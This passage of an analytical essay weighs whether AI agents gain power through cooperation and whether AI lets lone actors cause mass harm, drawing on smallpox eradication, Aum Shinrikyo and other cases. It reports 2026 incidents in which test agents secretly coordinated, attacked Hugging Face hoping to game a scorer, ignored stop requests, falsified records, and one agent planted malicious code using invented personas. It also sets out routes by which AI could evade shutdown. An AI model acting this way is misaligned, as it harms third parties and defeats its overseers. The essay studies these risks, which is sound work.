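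Her two categories also matter for the comparison with a lone individual. If AI remains labour that people direct, a million copies add to the power of whoever directs them. The copies have power of their own only to the extent that they pursue goals nobody gave them, and they would then need to cooperate to benefit from their numbers.

### Unplanned cooperation in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 went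 on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents had a narrow aim. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and within hours they had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

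The agents nevertheless cooperated extensively. They divided the work among themselves, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR's investigators sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Agents also passed notes to successors, so projects outlasted the agents that began them. METR concludes that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

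This resembles the sharing and saving of discoveries to which Grace attributes human power, but it took days rather than the generations human cultures took. It counts strongly against treating such agents as isolated individuals like Alice.

The agents OpenAI launched also fell far short of the perfect coordination in Karnofsky's scenario. Only a small minority of them took part in the activity. Some interfered with others' work and ignored requests to stop. Some read the messages, described the activity as unethical and declined to join, and others acted to prevent the transfer of private data. The agents were also poor judges of authority. One paused over whether an action was permitted, then went ahead when another agent, which had no right to approve anything, posted a message telling it to go.

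Ajeya Cotra, whose report supplied Karnofsky's numbers, was one of METR's investigators. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that this could grow as the company hands more work to compromised systems. Her view deserves weight because she knows the case, but she is extrapolating from very few incidents, and the later steps of her forecast require agents to hide their activity from people for a long time, which these agents hardly attempted. One reader suggested that the system was only trying very hard to complete its task. That may well be true, but it bears more on why the agents acted as they did than on what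 they could do.

A smaller case the same month shows how much a single agent can attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test across seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, and most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

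In the most serious sequence, that agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused. The agent had also left public offers to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It cautions that it can't yet tell how far the agent believed the situation was real, or how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

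### What AI systems need from people

Judged by what each can do in isolation, an AI system is more socially dependent than any human being. An isolated person can still fell a tree, but an AI model can do nothing until somebody runs its weights, which are only a file, on chips. The chips need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and large numbers of people make and maintain these things.

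But an AI system's suppliers, like a lone actor's, don't have to know what they are helping with. In July OpenAI paid for the chips and power that its agents used to attack another company.

Ordinary control over these inputs did much to stop the agents. METR found that the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though its investigators don't know why so many ended then. Other agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. An alert on 19 July led the company to investigate and begin stopping the runs, and it later "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face could also withdraw access, and it had already revoked the credentials involved by the time OpenAI asked for this, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

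This control works only if somebody notices in time and decides to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, but those on call saw no need to stop the evaluation. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, three days before it found that its own agents were responsible. AISI acted much faster, ending every run within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

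OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. The company also found that the ordinary instructions and controls in its public product could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer, which is a good reason not to treat the July figures as a measure of how AI behaves in everyday use.

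Human consent was a better safeguard where the agents had to ask for it. The maintainer in AISI's case could review the code and reject it. On much of the internet, a system grants access to anyone with a valid password or a way around the security, without a person deciding. Depending on other people therefore restrains an AI system much less than it restrains someone building a bridge, whose neighbours can see the work. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

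Karnofsky responds to the objection that people could switch off the servers by arguing that a large population of AI systems could probably find servers safe from shutdown. They could, for instance, recruit human allies to rent them, or appear to work for a company while using its machines for something else. He thinks a small number of systems could be dangerous too, since one that broke into enough servers could copy itself, make money and rent more.

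These routes are possible, and the July incidents make the break-ins easier to believe. Each route still depends on continued service from landlords, cloud companies, banks and power stations. The agents in July had no independent supply of computers and used ones that their operators had given them or that they had broken into. Karnofsky's argument is strongest if an AI can easily get these services without revealing what they are for, and weaker if suppliers check who is renting large amounts of computing power.

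### People with equally good tools

In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Grace proposes comparing AI agents with people who have the best available tools, which narrows the gap between them. An agent might still have advantages over a person whose tools had the same capabilities. Such tools might not exist, if the only way to train a system with those capabilities also produced an agent. An agent can also fit every step to the final goal and use its abilities without the delay of picking up a tool. Grace compares this last advantage with mental arithmetic, which helps a shopper choose between groceries but hardly matters for a large financial decision, where there is time to find a calculator. She concludes that people with tools might keep up on large, important tasks and fall behind where events move quickly.

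The Hugging Face attack was an event of the second kind. Fortune reports that Hugging Face used AI to defend itself, beginning with Anthropic's Opus. But the model that drove most of the attack was an unreleased internal OpenAI prototype, so the defenders could not have used it. Price can also limit access. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could compound the advantages they already have. Grace's objection therefore depends partly on who has access.

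The comparison also depends on how much a person with tools can supervise. Grace's 2026 essay says that human brains remain a heavy bottleneck even when tools improve them. In METR's inquiry, for example, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long records of what the agents had done. They could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits. These tools let three people reconstruct the work of more than a thousand agents within weeks, which supports Grace. But the investigators also describe the tools as often unreliable, and they found that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation.

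## The case that AI multiplies what one person can do

One person directing many copies of an AI system might have the working capacity of an organisation without recruiting anyone. Most people would use that capacity for ordinary purposes. The worry is about the few who want to kill large numbers of people, and the main premises behind that worry are older than present-day AI.

### Knowledge in place of materials and helpers

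Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in a *Wired* magazine essay that new technologies would remove the barriers that had made twentieth-century weapons hard to build (*Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy 2000). Nuclear weapons required closely guarded information and raw materials that were almost impossible to get, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy expected that people would be able to use genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that, unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an organism or machine that copies itself can keep spreading.

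One of the people Joy had in mind was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy proposed that people stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

Joy's forecast leaves knowledge as the only bottleneck among the four inputs that any project needs. The record so far doesn't support this. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that terrorist groups have also needed materials, organisation and the ability to carry out a plan, and that not knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only obstacle. But where knowledge is the obstacle, AI matters more than anything Joy described. In 2000 a would-be attacker still had to spend years learning a science, whereas an AI system might explain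 it in an afternoon or apply it for them.

### Why a few willing people would be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

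Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines different physics, in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept these "easy nukes" secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to his colleagues to persuade them to stop publishing. If the government had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, confiscating all the glass would have taken years, and people would have destroyed many cities in the meantime.

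Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide variety of motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

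Bostrom assumes that there is an "apocalyptic residual", a small number of people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will contain people who do. In the easy nukes case, civilisation would be destroyed if several hundred of these people each destroyed one city.

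This assumption is more modest than it sounds, because if one person in ten million would use such a weapon, that is 800 people in a world of eight billion.

A weapon could threaten civilisation even if it were somewhat harder to make. Bostrom describes a case in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive that. If the same five people could make a weapon in a year that kills billions in a single use, he expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

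### Whether it matters that the system obeys

Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, has written about Bostrom's hypothesis every year since his first notes on it (Nielsen 2023). He is looking for "recipes for ruin", which *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) defines as simple, cheap instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that someone will eventually find one if present institutions continue. He also expects that superintelligent AI, which would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would make that happen sooner.

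Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on the circumstances. A disease that would devastate one population does little harm to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if a shield against it was built first. Nielsen worries more about recipes that no feasible defence could stop.

Nielsen also thinks that most discussion of AI catastrophe concentrates on the wrong danger. He argues that a perfectly obedient system could do immense damage for an owner who wanted it to, so doubting that machines would turn against humanity is no reason to conclude, as some people do, that superintelligent AI will be safe. In his view, how much power the system confers matters more than whether that power goes to a user or to the system itself. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) extends this argument to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people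 intend. He argues that much of this work brings dangerous capabilities closer and does nothing to make the world less vulnerable to them.

Nielsen is right that obedience doesn't protect anyone when the person giving the orders is the danger. But a system can obey its developer and refuse its user. Even a very powerful system is no use to an attacker if it reliably follows a rule against helping with attacks. Nielsen answers that such rules won't last, because armies and open-source groups will want versions without them, and anyone with the weights can train them away cheaply. He adds that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal for developers, while people will always argue about what a system should refuse. These arguments are convincing for open weights but less so for a closed system whose developer can watch how people use it, so the importance of obedience depends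 on who has access to the weights.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) replaces Bostrom's yes-or-no hypothesis with a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen believes that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly made much smaller actors able to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. This last claim is the least secure of the three, because Nielsen says that he is not a biologist and that the experts he talks to disagree sharply about how well AI will be able to design living things.

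Nielsen admits a further difficulty that he can't remove. People found every route to catastrophe they can describe today without superhuman intelligence, so these routes can't show what superhuman intelligence would add. He suspects that physicists and chemists take recipes for ruin more seriously than economists do because their training gives them a sense of how much is still undiscovered in the physical world. That may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't establish who is right.

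### The handicap on projects that most people reject

Grace's case for the weakness of a single AI system rests on the premise that people achieve most things by cooperating. The same premise gives a reason to worry about people who use AI. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a wiki page from 2024 that Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, sets out the reasoning in five steps:

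1. Until now, large projects have required the labour of many people.
2. This is a handicap for projects that most people would refuse to work on, and a greater one for projects that other people would try to stop.
3. Projects to cause mass destruction are of both kinds, so they have had this handicap until now.
4. AI will allow large projects to go ahead with very little human labour, and so with the cooperation of very few people.
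5. AI will therefore make it easier to try to destroy the world, and more likely that someone succeeds.

Needing helpers can be a severe handicap. Suppose an organiser is recruiting for a violent plot, and of every 100 people he approaches, five agree to help, one calls the police, and 94 refuse but keep quiet. His chance of gaining a helper before somebody calls the police is five in six. If he needs no helpers, he avoids this risk. If he needs five, his chance of finding them all is $(5/6)^5$, or about 40%. If he needs fifty, it is $(5/6)^{50}$, or about one in 9,000.

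Suppose 45 of the fifty helpers would have spent their time on research, planning and correspondence. An AI system that did this work would cut the number of helpers to five and raise the organiser's chance of recruiting them all without being detected from one in 9,000 to 40%. If all fifty were needed to drive lorries and operate machines, a system that only works at a computer would not replace any of them. The fourth step is therefore much stronger for some projects than for others. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated actor with AI could potentially do what used to take teams of experts and significant resources. This claim is more plausible for expertise than for resources.

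Needing other people can also restrain what a group wants to do. According to Kempkey and colleagues, terrorist groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because it could alienate the people who supply their recruits, money and legitimacy. A group that could replace some of those recruits with software would have less reason to avoid such killing.

It is also hard to find collaborators for a good project if it is unpopular enough. A researcher whose colleagues all consider her theory absurd has this problem, and AI would help her in the same way.

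### A model of expected attacks

Bostrom's residual and the spread of ability fit into one formula. Suppose that everyone who is both willing and able to carry out a catastrophic attack tries once a year. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

$$E = N \times w \times a \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of people with access to the technology, $w$ is the share of them who are willing to attack, $a$ is the share of those willing people who are able to, and $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula in which expected harm is the attempt rate times the success rate times the severity. The first three factors here make up the attempt rate, and the model sets severity aside by counting only attacks above some fixed scale.

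The following numbers are invented. If one billion people have access and one in a million of them is willing, there are 1,000 willing people. One attempt in ten succeeds.

When ability is rare, one willing person in 10,000 can carry out an attack, and the world sees an attempt about once every ten years and a success about once a century. If AI makes ability common, so that one willing person in ten can attack, the same number of willing people produces 100 attempts and ten successes a year. The new attackers would probably be less skilled than the few experts before them, but even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, there would be one successful attack a year.

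This calculation assumes that people willing to cause mass destruction are as likely as anyone else to be able to. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei argued that mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and that the two may be negatively correlated because people with the necessary skills have usually invested years in a career and have a lot to lose. AI could break that correlation if it gives anyone the skills. Nielsen similarly observes that many people who have tried to bring about an apocalypse were seriously mentally ill and not very competent.

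The link between being willing to do harm and being unable to can't be very strong. Kaczynski was a trained mathematician, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited people with scientific expertise. But in the model, even a weak link matters. Suppose willing people are a tenth as likely as others to be able.

| Expected successful attacks | Ability rare (1 person in 10,000) | Ability common (1 person in 10) |
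|---|---|---|
| Skill and malice unrelated | 1 in 100 years | 10 a year |
| Willing people ten times less likely to be able, with or without AI | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 a year |
| Willing people ten times less likely to be able, until AI breaks the link | 1 in 1,000 years | 10 a year |

A negative correlation makes the past safer than it would otherwise have been. If the correlation persists once people have AI, it keeps the future ten times safer too. If AI removes it, the number of attacks rises ten-thousandfold instead of a thousandfold, and past experience becomes a very poor guide. The outcome depends on whether using AI for a difficult project still takes discipline and judgement. If a system only answers questions, its user still has to do much of the work, so the correlation would probably persist in part. It would be much weaker if an agent carried out the whole project.

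The model also shows when reducing the number of willing people helps. If attacks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in a year is $1 - e^{-E}$. Halving the number of willing people cuts this chance from about 1% to about 0.5% when ability is rare and $E$ is 0.01, but only from 99.995% to 99.3% when ability is common and $E$ is 10. The expected number of attacks halves in both cases, but if even one success would be intolerable, persuasion and policing that halved the number of willing people would be far from enough when ability is common.

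### Objections about size, will and persistence

One objection listed on the AI Impacts page is that its five steps describe an effect without indicating its strength. The same is true of the formula. If $w$, $a$ and $s$ could each be ten times higher or lower than the invented figures, the ten attacks a year could become anything from one a century to 10,000 a year. Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely that AI-assisted planning will raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, but they are confident only about the direction of these changes. They consider greater severity only a realistic possibility, because the physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain.

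In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the danger has been growing steadily since Joy's essay. It has less force against a prediction of sudden change, which would not show up in the data beforehand. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But Leahy's mistake shows only that experts can miss a discontinuity, and the same point could have been made in support of predicted discontinuities that never happened.

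Hardly anyone wants to cause mass harm. Bostrom's argument already allows for this, but its result depends heavily on how rare such people are. If only one person in a billion were willing, instead of one in a million, the model would give one successful attack a century even if the ability were common, the same rate it started with. Nielsen replies that many more people want power over others than want to end the world, and that rivalry between them could drive the use of dangerous technologies. That may be true, but it concerns governments and other ambitious groups, which can already recruit helpers, so it lends little support to the claim that lone actors are the problem.

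Many of the people who do want mass harm would give up, because a long project offers many chances to get stuck, bored or frightened. If someone has a 90% chance of carrying on after each of 20 steps, they have a 12% chance of reaching the end. An AI agent that did 15 of the steps would raise this to 59%, since it doesn't lose interest. That fivefold gain is large but far below the thousandfold increase in the model. The gain would be smaller if the five remaining steps were the physical ones and people were most likely to give up there. People's tendency to give up therefore weakens the argument most where the work is slow and manual.

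Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that societies will adapt, as they have to most new technologies, and will have AI to help them. The AI Impacts page similarly argues that additional cognitive labour should also speed up work on reducing the dangers. In the model, defence lowers $s$. With 100 attempts a year, keeping successes down to one a century would mean stopping 9,999 attempts in 10,000, compared with nine in ten before. Defenders might manage this against some kinds of attack but not others. Nielsen notes that societies control fire through building materials, alarms and inspections, without making matches safe, and that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this by 2014. He doubts that institutions could build such defences as fast as AI might uncover new threats.

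## Smallpox and other past cases of what takes many people and what takes few

The model of expected attacks used invented numbers, but history provides a few real ones for how many people it takes to cause or prevent mass death. Smallpox provides the most, because ending it took the help of nearly every government, while a single infected traveller could start an outbreak. The disease killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*.

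### How the world ended smallpox

In 1958 a Soviet delegate proposed to the World Health Assembly, the body that sets policy for the World Health Organization (WHO), that all countries join in eradicating smallpox. The Assembly agreed the next year but set aside no special funds. In 1967 the disease was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries and territories, and probably killing 1.5 to 2 million of them. These figures come from *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in the 1988 history of the campaign that Frank Fenner and four colleagues wrote for WHO. Some of them had run the campaign and so were judging their own work, but they acknowledge that it could have failed.

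WHO's intensified campaign against smallpox began on 1 January 1967 and aimed to eradicate the disease within ten years. The last natural case occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977, less than ten months after the deadline. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly endorsed the finding that smallpox had been eradicated.

*The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, another chapter of the history, reports that up to 150,000 people worked on the campaign at times. WHO never had more than 150 professional staff on it, at most six of them at headquarters. Nearly everyone else worked for their own country's health service. WHO could not make countries start or pay for a programme, so its staff had to persuade them, sometimes by going directly to heads of state.

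Between 1967 and 1979, international donors spent about $98 million on the campaign, and the countries where smallpox was endemic (constantly present) spent about $200 million. The total was about $23 million a year, while the disease cost the world more than $1,350 million in 1967 alone. Governments were still reluctant to pay. The Assembly approved the campaign's first annual WHO budget of $2.4 million by a very narrow margin, and *The Intensified Programme, 1967–1980* records that staff had to appeal personally for each voluntary contribution, often more than once.

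The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of people in every area while building a system for finding cases. In many countries, finding cases turned out to matter more. Smallpox caused a rash that any villager could recognise. Patients infected others only once they had the rash, and usually only people close to them. Those people fell ill ten to fourteen days later. A team that arrived in time could stop an outbreak by isolating the patients and vaccinating their contacts and most of their neighbours.

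The teams also traced each infection back to its source. If each patient infects one other person about two weeks later, one chain of infection produces about 26 cases in a year, so a country with 500 cases a year has only about 20 chains to break. To find them, the campaign asked every health post for a weekly report, even when it had seen no cases. India alone had 8,167 reporting units. When a post reported a patient, a team went to the village and asked about others. In Brazil, teams found an average of 50 more cases this way for each one reported. In Indonesia, they questioned schoolchildren, who knew who was ill in their villages and were more willing than adults to say so.

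This method required many fewer vaccinations but made the campaign depend on people's willingness to report cases. Some patients stayed away from health posts to avoid a compulsory stay in hospital. In some areas people burned the houses of the sick, so the sick kept quiet. Indian health workers suppressed reports because their supervisors treated new cases as proof of poor vaccination.

The campaign also needed the United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals in most other things. The Soviet Union gave more than 1,400 million doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979. The United States gave more than 190 million and provided almost all the international help for western and central Africa. Both countries stood to gain from eradication. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but a traveller from India caused an outbreak of 46 cases in Moscow at the end of 1959. By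 one estimate, the United States now recoups its entire contribution every 26 days.

Eradication had to succeed everywhere, which is much harder than succeeding in most places. If each of the 31 countries and territories had an independent 98% chance of success, the chance of all of them succeeding would have been about 53%. Countries could try again after a failure, and some had to. East Pakistan stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees brought smallpox back in 1972, after it had become Bangladesh. Fenner and his colleagues write that several national programmes came close to failing, and that unpredictable political events often decided whether they succeeded.

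### One traveller in Yugoslavia

*Smallpox in Non-endemic Countries*, also from the WHO history, describes an outbreak in Yugoslavia in 1972. On 15 February a priest came home to his village in Kosovo from a pilgrimage to Mecca. He had caught smallpox in Iraq on the way back, but when he fell ill the next day he blamed the long bus journey. He infected 11 people, including a 30-year-old teacher who infected 38 others. Doctors mistook the teacher's illness for a reaction to penicillin, showed him to students as an unusual case, and sent him from one hospital to another until he died.

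Nobody recognised the disease until 14 March, partly because Yugoslavia had not had a case for more than 40 years. Even then the investigators, most of whom needed interpreters, struggled to get answers. The priest never admitted having had a rash, and his life might have been in danger if his neighbours had identified him as the source.

Yugoslavia vaccinated 18 million of its 20.8 million people against smallpox in three weeks, though *Bioterrorism as a public health threat* (1998) puts the figure at 20 million. It also reports that some 10,000 people spent two weeks or more in isolation and that neighbouring countries closed their borders. 175 people fell ill and 35 died. Eurozine's *Vaccinating Yugoslavia* recounts that some people at first suspected a biological attack. Their suspicion was understandable, since an attack might have looked much the same in its first days.

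The contrast between one traveller and 18 million vaccinations exaggerates how many people it takes to contain an outbreak. Nearly all of the 18 million only received a vaccine. A little over 300 health teams did the vaccinating, with help from the people who staffed checkpoints and isolation centres. By 1972 health authorities rarely used mass vaccination against outbreaks, and in 1970 WHO had persuaded West Germany not to use it because it was unnecessary. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* compares 14 outbreaks and finds a median of 2,155 people vaccinated for each case. Yugoslavia vaccinated about 103,000 for each case, roughly five times as many as the next-highest country.

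The outbreak was just as unusual. Travellers brought smallpox into Europe from other continents 34 times between 1959 and 1974, and about two-thirds of the resulting outbreaks had five cases or fewer. Yugoslavia had to do so much more because the disease had gone unrecognised for a month. If a doctor had recognised the priest's illness in February, tracing and vaccinating the people he had met might have been enough.

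### Confining the virus

After smallpox stopped spreading between people, the virus survived only in laboratories. Suppressing it had required large numbers of health workers, but now it required only a small number of scientists and governments to give up their samples or guard them.

The need for this became obvious in Birmingham, England, in 1978. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the university's medical school, fell ill with smallpox on 11 August and died a month later. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. An official inquiry concluded that she had caught one of the laboratory's strains, but could not be certain how. Health officials vaccinated and monitored about 290 possible contacts. Only her mother caught the disease, and she recovered. Laboratories elsewhere took the warning seriously, and the number holding the virus fell from 13 in 1978 to 7 in 1979. By the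 mid-1980s only two official stocks remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. WHO inspects both sites, and its member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the stocks.

Confining the remaining samples of smallpox virus is far cheaper than eradicating the disease was, but it fails if anyone loses track of a sample. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s.

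It also relies on the honesty of the governments concerned. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication and given most of the donated vaccine, was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that it employed about 60,000 people at its height. Some specialists think he exaggerates parts of his story, but the programme certainly employed tens of thousands. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people and killed three around Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea near a Soviet test site. A weapons test probably caused the outbreak, though this has not been proven, and the outbreak became widely known only in 2002.

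Information about a virus is harder to restrict than physical samples. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the early 1990s, while governments were still debating whether to destroy the last samples of the virus. In 2018, a small team at the University of Alberta reported that it had made horsepox, a related virus that is harmless to people, in the laboratory. The team paid about $100,000 for the DNA, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

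The horsepox paper had three authors and the Soviet programme had 60,000 people, but the numbers aren't comparable because the Soviet Union was building factories, weapons and stockpiles, while the researchers only wanted a virus to study. Their work is good evidence that making a virus of this family no longer takes a state. It is poor evidence about what an untrained person could do, because the researchers had years of specialist training and a university laboratory. They also relied on companies for what they needed, and those companies could have refused to supply it. According to Transformer, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers want and why, but in early 2026 no US law required them to.

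### A rich group that fell short

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and then tried to cause it. Nielsen says it sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and reportedly more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to more than a billion. It had recruited chemists, physicists and biologists from good universities and built its own laboratories.

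The cult tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease, but as far as anyone knows it made nobody ill. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack also severely injured about 50 people. Transformer reports that it could have killed hundreds, potentially thousands, if the cult had carried out its original plan.

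Aum's size and wealth make its failure look more reassuring than it is. Most members knew nothing about the weapons. The leaders gave the work to a much smaller circle, chosen for loyalty as well as skill, and they hurried the subway attack because they expected a police raid. The result should therefore be judged as the work of perhaps a few dozen people, some of them badly suited to the job. A tool that supplied expertise might have made up for the poor choice of staff, but it would have helped less with the haste or with a leader whom nobody dared to contradict. Nielsen thinks developing such weapons is probably far easier today than it was for Aum. Even if he is right, a group like Aum would still have its other problems.

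### People who already had access

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's laboratory for infectious diseases, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A committee of the National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the anthrax came from, and some of his colleagues doubted his guilt. The FBI had also spent years pursuing a different scientist, whom it later cleared.

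If the FBI was right, one person carried out the attack alone, but he depended on an institution for his training, equipment and access to anthrax. If the FBI was wrong, nobody knows how many people took part, so the letters are not evidence of how many people such an attack takes.

The 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, although American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that this suggests people with the skills to carry out an attack seldom want to. She added that the world has seen fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge is what usually stops people.

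On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, killed himself and the other 149 people on board without a laboratory or a weapon. When the captain left the cockpit, Lubitz locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps. The captain could not get back in through the door, which was of a kind airlines had strengthened after the attacks of September 2001 to stop hijackers.

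The airline had given Lubitz almost everything he used. Anders Behring Breivik, whom Nielsen cites as an example of what one person can do today, spent years preparing before he killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Lubitz killed nearly twice as many with a job, a licence and a few minutes alone at the controls. An AI system would have added little to his power, since he already had the knowledge and labour he needed. His affordances made him dangerous, and the European regulator's first response was to recommend removing one of them, the chance to be alone, by keeping two people in the cockpit at all times.

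### When helpers refuse or inform

The argument that AI could remove a safeguard by replacing accomplices assumes that accomplices are a safeguard. The Soviet weapons programme is hard to reconcile with this. Suppose each of its 60,000 workers had only a one in a thousand chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance of all of them keeping quiet would be

$$0.999^{60{,}000} \approx 10^{-26}$$

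Yet the programme grew rapidly from the early 1970s, and the first senior insider to describe it to Western governments defected only in 1989. Outsiders had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

The calculation fails because the workers' choices were not independent. The state paid them well, housed many of them in closed towns and told them that the Americans were doing the same work. It could also punish anyone who talked. Many knew only their own part of the work, as most people on the Manhattan Project had. An organisation that can do all this is not greatly hindered by needing many helpers.

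Aum did some of this on a smaller scale. It cut its members off from their families and killed some who tried to leave. Most of the early warnings came from outsiders. A lawyer who represented members' families began investigating the cult in 1989, and Aum members murdered him, his wife and their baby son. Neighbours complained about fumes from one of its sites in 1994, and a newspaper reported suspicious chemical traces nearby on 1 January 1995. The police prepared a raid, but Aum attacked the subway before it took place.

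The people who might have raised the alarm about Lubitz were doctors, not helpers. They had judged him unfit to work, and one had recommended hospital treatment for his mental illness. He hid this from the airline, and the doctors, bound by strict confidentiality rules, did not report it.

Refusal and betrayal therefore matter most to people who have to recruit strangers and have no power over them. A state can use people who are unwilling, and an insider with enough access may not need help. If AI replaces accomplices, it should make the most difference to someone with aims like Asahara's but no followers, state power or insider access. No past case tests this directly, because people in that position have mostly achieved too little for historians to record.

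### Why protecting people often takes more of them

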